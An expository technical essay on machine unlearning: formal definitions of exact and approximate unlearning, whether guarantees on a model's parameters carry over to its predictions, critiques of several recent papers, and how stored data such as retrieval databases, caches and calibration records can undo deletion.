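# Machine unlearning when an adversary sees only a model's predictions

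## What does it mean for a model to forget, and what does an outsider see?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already learned from them. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026).

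*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with a real case. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, emailed researchers asking them to stop using the data of some participants who had withdrawn. Rows are easy to delete from a database, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters, a long list of numbers, and each record may have changed all of them slightly, so there is no separate row to delete for each patient.

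### Training, deletion and the retrained reference

A training algorithm A turns a dataset D into a vector of parameters θ, which fixes a function f_θ from an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's symptoms, to a prediction f_θ(x). The starting values of the parameters and the order in which the algorithm works through the examples depend on a random seed, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different parameters. A(D) therefore stands for a probability distribution over parameter vectors. Definitions of unlearning compare distributions because two individual models might differ only as a result of their seeds.

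Suppose someone asks the operator to remove part of the data, called the forget set, D_f. The remaining data are the retain set, D_r = D \ D_f. The sure way to comply is to discard the model and run A again on D_r alone. The result, A(D_r), is called the retrained reference, and the standard definitions of unlearning all use it as the baseline.

Operators would rather not retrain, mostly because of the cost. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi point out in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) that a strict operator would have to retrain every predictive model each time any user asked for deletion. This is impractical for large models. Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and it estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models. Researchers therefore look for an unlearning algorithm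 U, which takes the trained model, the dataset and the forget set and returns new parameters with much less computation than retraining.

If retraining is the standard, a model can forget an example and still classify it correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine an operator removing two circles from a dataset of shapes. A model retrained without them still recognises both because it has seen plenty of other circles. Their contrasting example is a picture of a cat that somebody labelled "chair". A model trained on the picture may repeat the label, while a model that never saw it would not. Good unlearning therefore leaves the model able to recognise the circles and removes any tendency to label the cat a chair.

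Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, reach the same conclusion by considering privacy. If a model's remaining training would have given it some skill at a task, but it performs at chance on that task, an observer can infer that the model once learned the task and that someone later ordered it to forget.

Triantafillou and colleagues would rename all this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including whatever the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set. The definitions below describe what they call untraining, though nearly everyone calls it unlearning.

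### Exact and approximate unlearning

U achieves exact unlearning if, for every dataset D and every forget set D_f within it,

U(A(D), D, D_f) =_d A(D_r),

where =_d means "has the same distribution as". Someone who holds the resulting parameters, and who knows everything about the procedure, can then do no better than guess whether they came from U or from retraining.

The condition is strict about the forget set but requires almost nothing else. Liu and colleagues observe that a training algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same constants satisfies it with a U that does nothing, so the definition must be paired with a requirement that the model be useful. The condition also doesn't protect the people whose data stay. Ginart and colleagues remark that even an operation that published the entire dataset could support deletion, because the operator would only have to publish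 it again without the deleted record.

Exact equality is hard to reach cheaply, so much of the literature accepts a near match, in a form that comes from differential privacy, the theory of how much a single record may change a published result. Two random outcomes X and Y are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every event S,

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ and Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

Neel and colleagues build their definition of unlearning on this relation, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still uses the same form. In the basic version, U is an (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm for A if U(A(D), D, D_f) and A(D_r) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable for every D and D_f. An event is any yes-or-no fact about the parameters, such as whether the seventh weight is positive. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and the seventh weight is positive in 20% of retraining runs, it must be positive in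 between about 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearning runs. With ε = δ = 0 the two distributions are identical, and *Position* (2025), a paper on unlearning and AI regulation, uses this condition to distinguish exact from approximate unlearning.

The formula comes from differential privacy, but unlearning uses it to make a different comparison. Differential privacy compares training with a record to training without it, and it limits the influence of every record, whether or not anyone later asks for deletion. Unlearning compares two ways of producing a model without the forget set, and it does not limit how much the retained records influence that model.

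Liu and colleagues use a different relaxation, which they take from Ginart and colleagues. In their version (A, U) satisfies δ-unlearning if, for every D, every D_f and every set E of parameter vectors,

Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ E] ≤ (1/δ) · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ E].

This δ is different from the δ in (ε, δ)-unlearning, and confusing them reverses the meaning. The δ in (ε, δ)-unlearning is a small probability added to the bound, so a value near zero makes the guarantee strong. In δ-unlearning, the bound is divided by δ, and a value near zero makes the guarantee almost worthless. At δ = 0.01, for example, the unlearned model may fall in some set a hundred times as often as a retrained one. The best value is δ = 1, because the inequality then holds for every set and its complement, which forces the two distributions to be equal. In the notation of (ε, δ)-unlearning, δ-unlearning has ε = ln(1/δ), no additive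 term, and only one of the two inequalities.

Dropping the other inequality allows an unlearning method never to return some models that retraining can produce. Suppose retraining ends in model m₁ or model m₂ with probability 1/2 each, while U always returns m₁. The one-sided condition holds with δ = 1/2, since m₁ has probability 1 after unlearning and 1/2 after retraining. The two-sided condition fails for every ε unless its additive δ is at least 1/2, because U never returns m₂. An observer who finds m₂ can therefore be certain that U did not produce it. Ginart and colleagues mention this possibility when they introduce the definition, and Liu and colleagues also remark on the asymmetry.

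The definition also became narrower when it moved from Ginart and colleagues' paper to Liu and colleagues'. Ginart and colleagues state it for the model together with its metadata, meaning the saved partial computations and data structures that an operator keeps to speed up later deletions. This is a full-state guarantee, since it covers the parameters and whatever else the system stores. Liu and colleagues state it only for sets of parameter vectors, which makes it a parameter guarantee that puts no condition on what else the operator keeps.

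### Who is looking

A parameter guarantee protects against someone who can read the parameters, whom security researchers call a white-box adversary. A black-box adversary can only send inputs and read outputs, like anyone who uses a model through a website or a paid interface. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, instead reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. For unlearning, the definition based on parameter access alone is more useful, because an attacker who already has the training data has little left to find out. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

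The basic attack on training data is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Confirming that a record was included can be damaging by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that person's diagnosis.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how to mount the attack through an interface alone. Models often behave differently on their training examples, typically predicting with more confidence. To learn this difference, the attacker chooses data and trains "shadow models" on it to imitate the target, and so knows which records each shadow model was trained on. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on their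 training records from their outputs on other records, and applies it to the target's output on the record in question. Against models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for the model from Google's service and 74% for the one from Amazon's.

Those were small classifiers that were strongly prone to overfitting, and language models are harder to attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled up one of the strongest known attacks to models of up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings its area under the ROC curve was below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

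Membership inference is a good test of unlearning because a deleted record should look no more like a training member to someone querying the unlearned model than to someone querying the retrained reference. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) evaluates its method this way. Its adversary knows the general unlearning procedure and can submit any inputs and read the prediction scores, but cannot see the parameters or the system's stored "prototype representations".

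### The output function and its two readings

Liu and colleagues imagine a more ordinary adversary. A service robot learns to help its owner through a medical treatment. The owner recovers, a friend is coming to visit, and the owner does not want the robot to show any sign of what it learned. The friend will see what the robot does and may ask it to do things, but will not extract its weights.

To cover such cases Liu and colleagues let the adversary reach the model only through an output function O, and they replace A and U in the definitions by O composed with each. Exact unlearning becomes

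O ∘ U(A(D), D, D_f) =_d O ∘ A(D_r),

and δ-unlearning becomes

Pr[O ∘ U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ E] ≤ (1/δ) · Pr[O ∘ A(D_r) ∈ E],

where E is now a set of possible outputs. The same substitution works for (ε, δ)-unlearning. The result in each case is an output guarantee, a promise about what the adversary observes and about nothing else.

As Liu and colleagues say, this assumption is more general, because it includes the original definition as the case where O returns θ. If O returns f_θ(x), the adversary sees a prediction on x. An operator can also choose an O that shows less, such as the top label without its probability. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) describes the same distinction in the wider literature, where "the model" sometimes means its weights and sometimes the mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights produce. It reports that the output version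 is sometimes called weak unlearning. Neel and colleagues make a related distinction between what an operator publishes and the state it keeps secret.

Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about the second argument of the output function. They write the function as O(θ, D), where D is the training dataset in the definitions just above. In the same sentence, however, they declare it as a map O: Θ × X → 𝒪, where Θ is the set of parameter vectors, X the space of input data and 𝒪 the set of outputs. This makes the second argument an input to be queried, as in their example O(θ, x) = f_θ(x). Composing O with A does not resolve the inconsistency, because in these definitions A and U return only parameters and so do not supply the second argument.

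When x is a query, the adversary chooses it and receives the prediction f_θ(x). The training data can affect this prediction only through the parameters θ.

On the stored-data reading, the operator O uses a store of data M as well as θ, so a query x returns O(θ, M, x). The definition is then incomplete unless it specifies what M contains for both the retrained reference and the unlearned model. For the retrained reference, the natural choice is the retain set or something computed from it. After unlearning, M might also be the retain set, or it might still be all of D, and the formula of Liu and colleagues does not specify which.

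They almost certainly meant the query reading. The declaration, the example and their experiments, which compare f_θ(x) across models, all support it, and the D looks like a slip. But the stored-data reading describes many real systems. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training records and labels a new input from the closest ones. Language models with retrieval-augmented generation, which NIST describes as drawing on corporate databases and documents, answer partly from text stored outside their parameters. Even the agent that Liu and colleagues build keeps raw examples from earlier tasks in an "episodic memory", though it uses them to rehearse old skills during later training, not to make predictions.

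An operator who has proved a guarantee about a model's parameters has to specify what kind of system answers the queries before determining whether the predictions are also safe. The query reading and the stored-data reading give different answers.

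## Does a guarantee on the parameters carry over to the predictions?

If a system answers a query from its parameters alone, a parameter guarantee carries over to its predictions with the same ε and δ. This is because post-processing, which means applying a function that takes no further information from the data, cannot make two random outcomes easier to tell apart.

### The proof

Let θ_u stand for parameters that come out of the unlearning algorithm and θ_r for parameters of the retrained reference, and suppose that the two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Fix a query x and any set E of possible outputs, such as the single answer "cat". Let S be the set of all parameter vectors that give an output in E:

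S = {θ : O(θ, x) ∈ E}.

The output lands in E exactly when the parameters land in S, so

Pr[O(θ_u, x) ∈ E] = Pr[θ_u ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ_r ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[O(θ_r, x) ∈ E] + δ.

Exchanging θ_u and θ_r gives the other inequality. The middle step can apply the parameter guarantee to the set S, however complicated its shape, because the guarantee covers every set of parameter vectors. Each inequality carries over to the predictions independently of the other, so the one-sided δ-unlearning of Liu and colleagues carries over too.

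Some outputs are random even when the parameters are fixed, as when a language model samples its next word. The inequality still holds if the random numbers O uses are independent of the parameters and the data, because the argument above applies for each value of those numbers and averaging over the values preserves the inequality.

This is why Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, define unlearning over sets of models rather than over what the operator publishes. They remark that the definition over models can only be stronger. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) makes the same point for other measures of the difference between two distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Passing both distributions through the same randomised map never increases the difference.

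The proof also covers any number of queries, even if the adversary uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The parameters θ, the adversary's strategy and some independent random numbers together determine the full record of queries and answers. That record is therefore a randomised function of θ, so the guarantee applies to all of it with the same ε.

More queries do not weaken the guarantee. The operator draws θ once, and the parameter guarantee already allows for an adversary who reads θ directly, so no series of queries can reveal more than θ itself. In differential privacy, the privacy loss usually adds up over queries, but this happens when the operator computes each answer afresh from the private data. Knowing the dataset does not help the adversary either, because the guarantee holds for each D and D_f separately.

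### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter. Unlearning draws it from N(0.1, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and retraining draws it from N(0, 1). An observer sees some information about the parameter and guesses which procedure produced the model. The observer's distinguishing advantage is the probability of guessing "unlearned" when the model was unlearned, minus the probability of guessing "unlearned" when it was retrained.

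An observer who sees θ does best by guessing "unlearned" whenever θ exceeds 0.05, the midpoint between the two means. θ exceeds 0.05 with probability 0.520 after unlearning and 0.480 after retraining, so the advantage is about 0.04. If the two procedures are equally likely beforehand, the observer guesses right 52% of the time.

Now suppose the model answers a query x with "yes" if θ > x and "no" otherwise, and the observer can ask only about x = 2. The answer is "yes" with probability 0.0287 after unlearning and 0.0228 after retraining, an advantage of about 0.006. An observer who can choose the queries could find θ to any precision by bisection, but their advantage would still be at most 0.04. In this example, the single query x = 0.05 is enough to reach that maximum.

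The same pair of distributions satisfies (ε, δ)-indistinguishability for many combinations of ε and δ, including (0, 0.04), (0.1, 0.0088) and (0.3, 0.00005). No ε works with δ = 0, because the ratio of the two densities, e^(0.1θ − 0.005), grows without limit as θ increases.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning using this kind of test, between N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1). At μ = 0.1, an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate detects unlearning 6.1% of the time. The definition also applies to models with many parameters. If two parameter vectors are a distance d apart and every coordinate of both gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, telling the results apart is exactly as hard as the one-parameter test with μ = d/σ, however many coordinates there are.

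### Closeness in distance is a different property

That result depends on the noise. If unlearning always returns the parameter θ = 0.001 and retraining always returns θ = 0, the event "θ > 0.0005" has probability 1 under unlearning and 0 under retraining, even though the two values are very close. No (ε, δ)-guarantee with δ below 1 holds, and an observer who sees θ can always tell which procedure produced it. If both procedures add noise with standard deviation 1, the observer's advantage falls to about 0.0004.

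Two models can also be far apart even when they are drawn from the same distribution. For example, two independent draws from N(0, 1) differ by about 1.13 on average. So we cannot tell from the distance between two models, small or large, whether their distributions are close.

Certified methods typically compute parameters near the retrained solution and then add enough noise to hide the remaining gap. Pandey and colleagues take one step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, and add Gaussian noise scaled to a bound on the remaining error. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses Gaussian noise whose spread varies with direction, and proves the two inequalities for every measurable set of parameters. Both papers compare the result with that of the same noisy procedure started from the retrained solution. If the reference had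 no noise, the noise added to the unlearned model would distinguish the two.

A bound on the distance between parameters is easy to mistake for a bound on the distance between distributions. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) states a theorem of "approximate certified removal", which bounds the total variation distance between the results of its method and those of retraining. Total variation distance is the largest advantage any observer can have in telling the two apart. The proof sketch goes from a bound on the distance between two parameter vectors to the closeness of their predictions, and then cites Pinsker's inequality. That inequality needs a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the sketch does not supply. The sketch does support the claim that the two models give similar predictions on an input, but an observer who reads exact scores can still tell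 0.700 from 0.701.

### The "parameter–output gap"

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, 2026) argue that users can learn almost nothing about a model's outputs from a guarantee on its parameters. If they are right, the proof above must be wrong or irrelevant, so their evidence should be examined closely.

In the model f(x) = a·b·x, with parameters a and b, changing b by a small amount h moves the parameters a distance |h| and the output by |a·h·x|. With a = 1,000 and x = 1, a change of 0.001 in b shifts the output by 1. In a theorem on multilayer networks, the effects of small changes multiply from layer to layer.

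Their experiment uses five pretrained image classifiers and 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In each network, they flipped only the signs of randomly chosen weights in the first layer. They tried ten flip probabilities and, for each network, kept the largest change that moved the full parameter vector by no more than 2% of its length.

| Network | Probability of flipping a first-layer weight | Relative distance moved | Drop in accuracy (points) | Images with a changed prediction |
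|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 1.31% | 19.52 | 34.08% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.20 | 1.72% | 71.40 | 94.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.15 | 1.99% | 11.90 | 23.58% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.50 | 1.56% | 81.86 | 99.14% |
| EffNet-B0 | 0.05 | 1.81% | 15.34 | 30.36% |

The distances are small partly because the first layer holds few of a network's weights. Scrambling half of that layer in ConvNeXt-T moved the network's parameters by only 1.56%. Even so, the table is good evidence that a small parameter distance does not show that two models behave alike.

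The sign-flip experiment by Alkhatib and colleagues has no bearing on (ε, δ)-guarantees. It compares two fixed networks, which anyone who reads the weights can tell apart with certainty. Such a pair satisfies no (ε, δ)-guarantee with δ below 1, so it cannot show what happens when one holds. Alkhatib and colleagues define unlearning by (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, but their criticism describes the aim as bringing the unlearned parameters as close as possible to the retrained ones. They conclude that "approximate indistinguishability cannot be expected to translate into approximate behavioral equivalence", but the proof contradicts this if "behavioral equivalence" means a similar distribution of outputs.

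Their own linear model, whose output is a·b·x, shows what goes wrong. Suppose a is fixed and b follows N(b₀, σ²) after retraining and N(b₀ + h, σ²) after unlearning. The output then shifts by |a·h·x|, which may be huge, but its standard deviation is |a·x|·σ, so the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation is still h/σ. If h is a tenth of σ, the observer's advantage is 0.04 for every nonzero a and x.

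Another experiment in the same paper does suggest that an operator who adds noise to obtain a guarantee may end up with a useless model. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 on every weight cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 81.20% to 31.68%, and noise of 0.002 cut RepVGG-A2's from 76.96% to 0.08%. The damage depends on the kind of model. In Pandey and colleagues' simulations of logistic regression with 500 to 5,000 parameters, the gap in prediction error between the noisy unlearned model and the retrained one shrank roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. For deep networks, the loss of accuracy may well be the better argument against parameter guarantees, though it concerns whether they are practical, not whether they carry over to predictions.

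### Comparing one model with one model

Alkhatib and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that does involve a certified method. They use it to unlearn an image, then compute a saliency map, which shows the regions that most influenced the prediction. The map looks quite different from the retrained model's. But a saliency map is a function of the parameters and the image, so the proof implies that, over many runs, the maps from unlearning must be distributed nearly like the maps from retraining. Comparing one map from each cannot test this, because the maps from two retrained models might differ just as much.

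*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports substantial disagreement between identical runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including on images that the networks classify correctly. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) finds that two networks that differ only in their random seeds disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. Such runs come from the same distribution, so they satisfy the definition with ε = δ = 0 even though their predictions differ.

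The most direct challenge to the transfer comes from Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), who claim in *The Unseen Threat* that slightly altered copies of the forget set can expose an unlearned model even when a guarantee holds. They accept that post-processing protects the two distributions. An adversarial example, meaning an input altered slightly to change a model's answer, is a function of the model and so inherits the guarantee. But they claim in Proposition 1 that the protection weakens for specific models drawn from those distributions. They state that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), the adversarial examples found against the two models have probabilities that differ by a factor of at least e^(2ε), for every set of examples.

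The proposition is false as stated. If the set contains all possible inputs, any adversarial example belongs to it with probability 1, whichever model it came from, so the two probabilities are equal.

The mistake is in the proof of the proposition, which treats an upper bound as an exact probability. The bound comes from a lemma in the paper, which shows that models more than e^(2ε) times as likely under one procedure as under the other occur with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). In the Gaussian example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0088, the bound is about 18%, but the true probability is 4.6%. If unlearning is exact, the true probability is zero.

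Models of this kind can exist, and an observer who draws one learns more than usual. The additive δ in the definition allows for them, and the 0.04 ceiling in the example already accounts for them.

In Proposition 2 of the same paper, Hsu and colleagues state that disagreement near a sample is inevitable in high dimensions. The proposition relies on the same reversed bound and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of the input space. Hsu and colleagues also confuse equal distributions with equal models when they write that perfect indistinguishability would rule out disagreement on the training data.

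### What the perturbation experiments found

The experiments don't depend on these propositions. Hsu and colleagues removed half the training images of one class from each of three datasets: a small five-class subset of CIFAR-10 (100 images removed), the full CIFAR-10 set (2,000 removed) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared up to eleven existing unlearning methods with a retrained network. For each removed image, they made 100 slightly perturbed copies and counted how often each model labelled them correctly. They define the image's "residual knowledge" as the unlearned model's success rate divided by the retrained model's. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognises the altered copies more often.

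At a noise level of 0.013, which is too faint to see, the ratio exceeded 1 for 11% of the forget images in the small setting, with a method based on a linear approximation of the network. It exceeded 1 for 8.5% on full CIFAR-10, with noisy gradient descent. At 0.031, the figures were 48% in the small setting and 7% on full CIFAR-10. Plain gradient descent on the retain set left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. This is unsurprising because that method still classified every forget image correctly, while the retrained network misclassified 9.5% of them.

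The error rates on the full CIFAR-10 forget set change how the ratios should be interpreted. The last row shows RURK, the remedy that Hsu and colleagues propose.

| Model | Error with no noise | Error at noise 0.0125 | Error at noise 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.6% | 16.6% |
| Retrained | 10.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 13.6% | 50.1% | 90.9% |
| RURK | 11.1% | 23.3% | 61.9% |

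On average, noisy gradient descent made the network much worse than the retrained one at recognising altered forget images, although a minority of the images had a ratio above 1.

Hsu and colleagues don't include a second retrained network as a control. They compare the retrained model only with itself, so its disagreement is zero and its ratio is 1 by construction. A second network, retrained independently, would also do better than the first on some images and worse on others. Without knowing how often, it is unclear how much of the 8.5% reflects leftover influence rather than a different seed. A gap between 27% and 91% error is harder to attribute to seeds.

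*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds for image classification and found that unlearning results can depend strongly on which trained model they start from. Repeating only the unlearning step does not usually account for this variation.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes the right kind of control, though it examines internal representations rather than predictions. It measures how much valid retrained networks differ from one another on CIFAR-10 and tests whether unlearned networks fall outside that range. A held-out retrained network showed no detectable signature on most of the six diagnostics and was inconclusive on one. Every unlearning method fell outside the range on all six, except one that was inconclusive on two.

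So common methods probably leave traces that retraining would not. This is compatible with the proof, which also implies that if outputs differ by more than ε and δ allow, the parameters never satisfied the guarantee. Hsu and colleagues note that several of the methods they test have theoretical guarantees, but they compute no ε or δ for the networks in their experiments. Their results are evidence about those networks and don't show that a guarantee on the parameters can fail to carry over to the predictions.

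RURK fine-tunes the model to keep its loss low on the retain set while raising its loss on perturbed copies of the forget images. Its average gap from retraining on CIFAR-10, across accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets and resistance to membership inference, was 2.65 percentage points, just below the next best method's 2.71. Near the forget images, however, it overshoots, misclassifying 62% of the copies at the highest noise level against 27% for the retrained network. If retraining is the standard, a ratio well below 1 is also a failure, and an observer could take such unusual weakness as a sign of deletion, much as Liu and colleagues warned about chance performance. Hsu and colleagues themselves describe a trade-off in which training against larger perturbations weakens the indistinguishability guarantee.

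### When the transfer holds

To carry over to the predictions, a guarantee on the parameters must bound how much their distribution after unlearning can differ from their distribution after retraining. The bound must hold for the probability of every set of parameter values, over the randomness of both procedures. A small distance between parameters or a good score on a few trained models is not enough.

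The proof requires that the output depend only on the parameters, the query and independent random numbers. It does not apply to a system that also uses stored records, unless the guarantee covers those records too.

For a guarantee on the parameters to carry over to the predictions, the unlearned and retrained models must use the same output function. Suppose an operator unlearns a person's data and also adds a filter that blocks questions about that person. A retrained model without the filter would answer them, so an adversary could infer the deletion from the blocked questions even if the parameters matched perfectly.

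The deletion request must not depend on hidden randomness left over from training, unless the guarantee allows for that dependence. Gupta and colleagues point out that people may request deletion because of what a published model revealed about them, which creates such a dependence.

Finally, a guarantee for one release holds however often the adversary queries it, but it does not cover a comparison between two releases. Even if an unlearned model looks like a retrained one when seen alone, it may differ from the original model by a small correction that separate training runs would almost never produce. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore states its guarantee for the joint distribution of the whole sequence of releases.

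## What changes when a prediction also draws on stored data?

When a system answers queries from a store M as well as its parameters θ, the adversary receives O(θ, M, x), and the proof that extends a parameter guarantee to the predictions fails at its first step. That step applies the guarantee to the set of all parameter vectors that give an output in E. With a store, whether θ gives an output in E can also depend on M, so the outputs in E correspond to a set of pairs (θ, M), and a parameter guarantee does not limit the probability of such a set.

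Stored data M is harmless if it is unrelated to the training data, as a list of postcodes might be, or if the system always computes it from θ by the same rule. In both cases, the output is still post-processing of the parameters. M becomes a problem when it adds information about the forget set that θ alone does not reveal.

### A record that still answers queries

Suppose a clinic uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict a disease from one blood measurement. The classifier gives each new patient the majority label among the k stored patients with the closest measurements. Training sets the model's only parameter, k. The clinic stores the records of three healthy patients, with measurements of 1, 2 and 6, and of Alice, who has the disease and a measurement of 4. Training would choose k = 1 with or without Alice's record.

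Alice asks the clinic to delete her data. Retraining without her record would produce the same k, so an operator who applies the definition of exact unlearning only to the parameter can satisfy it by changing nothing. But Alice's record is still the nearest one to a query of x = 4.1, so the system returns "disease". A retrained classifier would use the patient at 6, who is slightly closer than the one at 2, and return "healthy". This one query distinguishes the two systems with certainty, so no (ε, δ)-guarantee on the outputs holds with δ below 1.

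Deleting Alice's record from the store solves the problem here. It would not be enough if her record had changed the choice of k, because k would still depend on her record after the deletion.

### A deleted bit in two halves

A second example shows why checking the parameters and the store separately can fail. It uses the XOR operation (⊕), which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

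Alice's record is a single bit b. Training draws a random bit R, sets the parameter to θ = b ⊕ R, and saves R in the store as M. Without her record, training sets θ and M to independent random bits. When Alice asks for deletion, the operator changes nothing. If b = 1, the pair (θ, M) is therefore still (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability 1/2, whereas training without her record gives each of the four possible pairs probability 1/4.

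| Parameter θ | Stored bit M | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In both cases θ is 1 half the time, so the parameter guarantee holds with ε = δ = 0. The same guarantee holds for the stored bit M. But if the system outputs θ ⊕ M, the unlearned version returns b ⊕ R ⊕ R = b every time, while a retrained version returns b only half the time.

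The event "the output is not b" has probability 0 after unlearning and 1/2 after retraining, so δ must be at least 1/2 however large ε is. If Alice's record were 20 bits long and training masked each bit in this way, the unlearned system would always return the record, while a retrained one would return it about once in a million runs.

### The full-state guarantee

The guarantee therefore has to cover the joint distribution of the parameters and the store. Write Â(D) for the pair (θ, M) that training produces, and let Û be an unlearning algorithm that takes this pair and the forget set and returns a new pair. Û does not need the dataset as a separate argument, because any data that the operator keeps for later deletions belong to M. The system satisfies the (ε, δ) full-state guarantee if, for every D and every D_f,

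Û(Â(D), D_f) and Â(D_r) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

The earlier proof also applies here, with S as the set of all pairs (θ, M) for which O(θ, M, x) falls in E. The predictions therefore satisfy the guarantee with the same ε and δ. A weaker guarantee on the pair may be enough for a particular output function, for example one that never reads some part of the store. But if the guarantee on predictions has to hold for every output function, the full guarantee on the pair is necessary, because one of those functions outputs the pair itself.

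The full-state guarantee is easy to obtain in the common case where the store is exactly the retain set after both unlearning and retraining. The store is then constant for a given D and D_f, so a parameter guarantee extends to the parameters and store together with the same ε and δ. This covers a nearest-neighbour classifier or a plain collection of documents, provided that the operator actually removes the deleted items and the store holds nothing computed from them.

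### Where systems keep data

In some models, the distinction between parameters and stored data is only a convention. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel stores certain training records, called support vectors. It labels an input by measuring its similarity to each of these records and multiplying each similarity by a learned weight. An operator who counted only the weights as parameters would overlook the records.

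Operators can more easily overlook other stored data, such as the calibration scores used in conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels. The method scores how badly each label fits the input and keeps those that score no higher than a threshold, which it takes from the scores of held-out calibration records. With 19 such records and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose Alice asks the operator to delete her calibration record, the two largest scores are 0.60 and 0.80, and hers is lower. The network never trained on her record, so its parameters already match retraining exactly. Her score still affects the threshold, which is 0.60 with her score in the set but rises to 0.80 without it, because the rule for 18 records picks the largest score. If the operator leaves her score in place, the answer omits a label that scores 0.70, which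 it would include after deletion.

Liu and colleagues describe continual-learning methods whose rehearsal memories store both raw examples from each task and the network's final-layer outputs on them. The outputs saved for one task may also reflect other tasks the network had already learned. If the network's owner later wants it to forget one of those earlier tasks, deleting that task's examples does not remove its influence on the saved outputs, and later training fits the network to those outputs.

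A cache can undo unlearning altogether, because it returns an answer computed by the old model without running the new one. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that succeeds in one place while another path still exposes the target. It proposes testing a system with retrieval on and off, with full caches, on replicas, and after rebuilding its search index.

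An agent that writes notes to itself creates more places to search for data that must be deleted. In *Agentic Unlearning* (2026), the agent derives summaries, reflections and knowledge graph entries from raw memories. The deletion method follows these dependencies and counts references, so it can treat an item that depends only on the deleted memory differently from one that also depends on others. It also adds the deleted memory's identifier to a permanent list of items that retrieval must not return. The list protects only the retrieval paths that check it. A system that never held the memory would have no such entry, so the entry breaks the full-state guarantee even if no query ever reveals it.

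### Language models that retrieve documents

Retrieval-augmented generation resembles the nearest-neighbour classifier on a much larger scale. The system converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the system finds the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding and adds their text to the language model's prompt.

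Adding a document to the store doesn't change the model's parameters. If the document was never in the training data, the parameters already match those of a model retrained without it. An unlearning guarantee on the parameters then holds with ε = δ = 0, even though the system still quotes the document.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how much stored data an ordinary user could extract from a retrieval system. They tested 16 systems, using four language models and two collections, one of company emails and one of medical consultations. Their attacker could only send prompts and read responses, and knew neither the model nor the documents. The attack extracted 35% of the data from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the other attacks they tried extracted nothing. Returning only documents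 that closely matched the query reduced the leak but did not stop it, and made the system somewhat less useful. The experiment did not involve deletion, and the percentage may differ for newer models. But if an operator removes a document from the model's parameters and leaves it in the store, it is as exposed to this kind of attack as any other stored document.

Deleting the document from the database at least stops users from receiving it. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five vector databases in 270 trials, then repeated a query for which the deleted record had ranked first. The record never appeared in the top 40 results.

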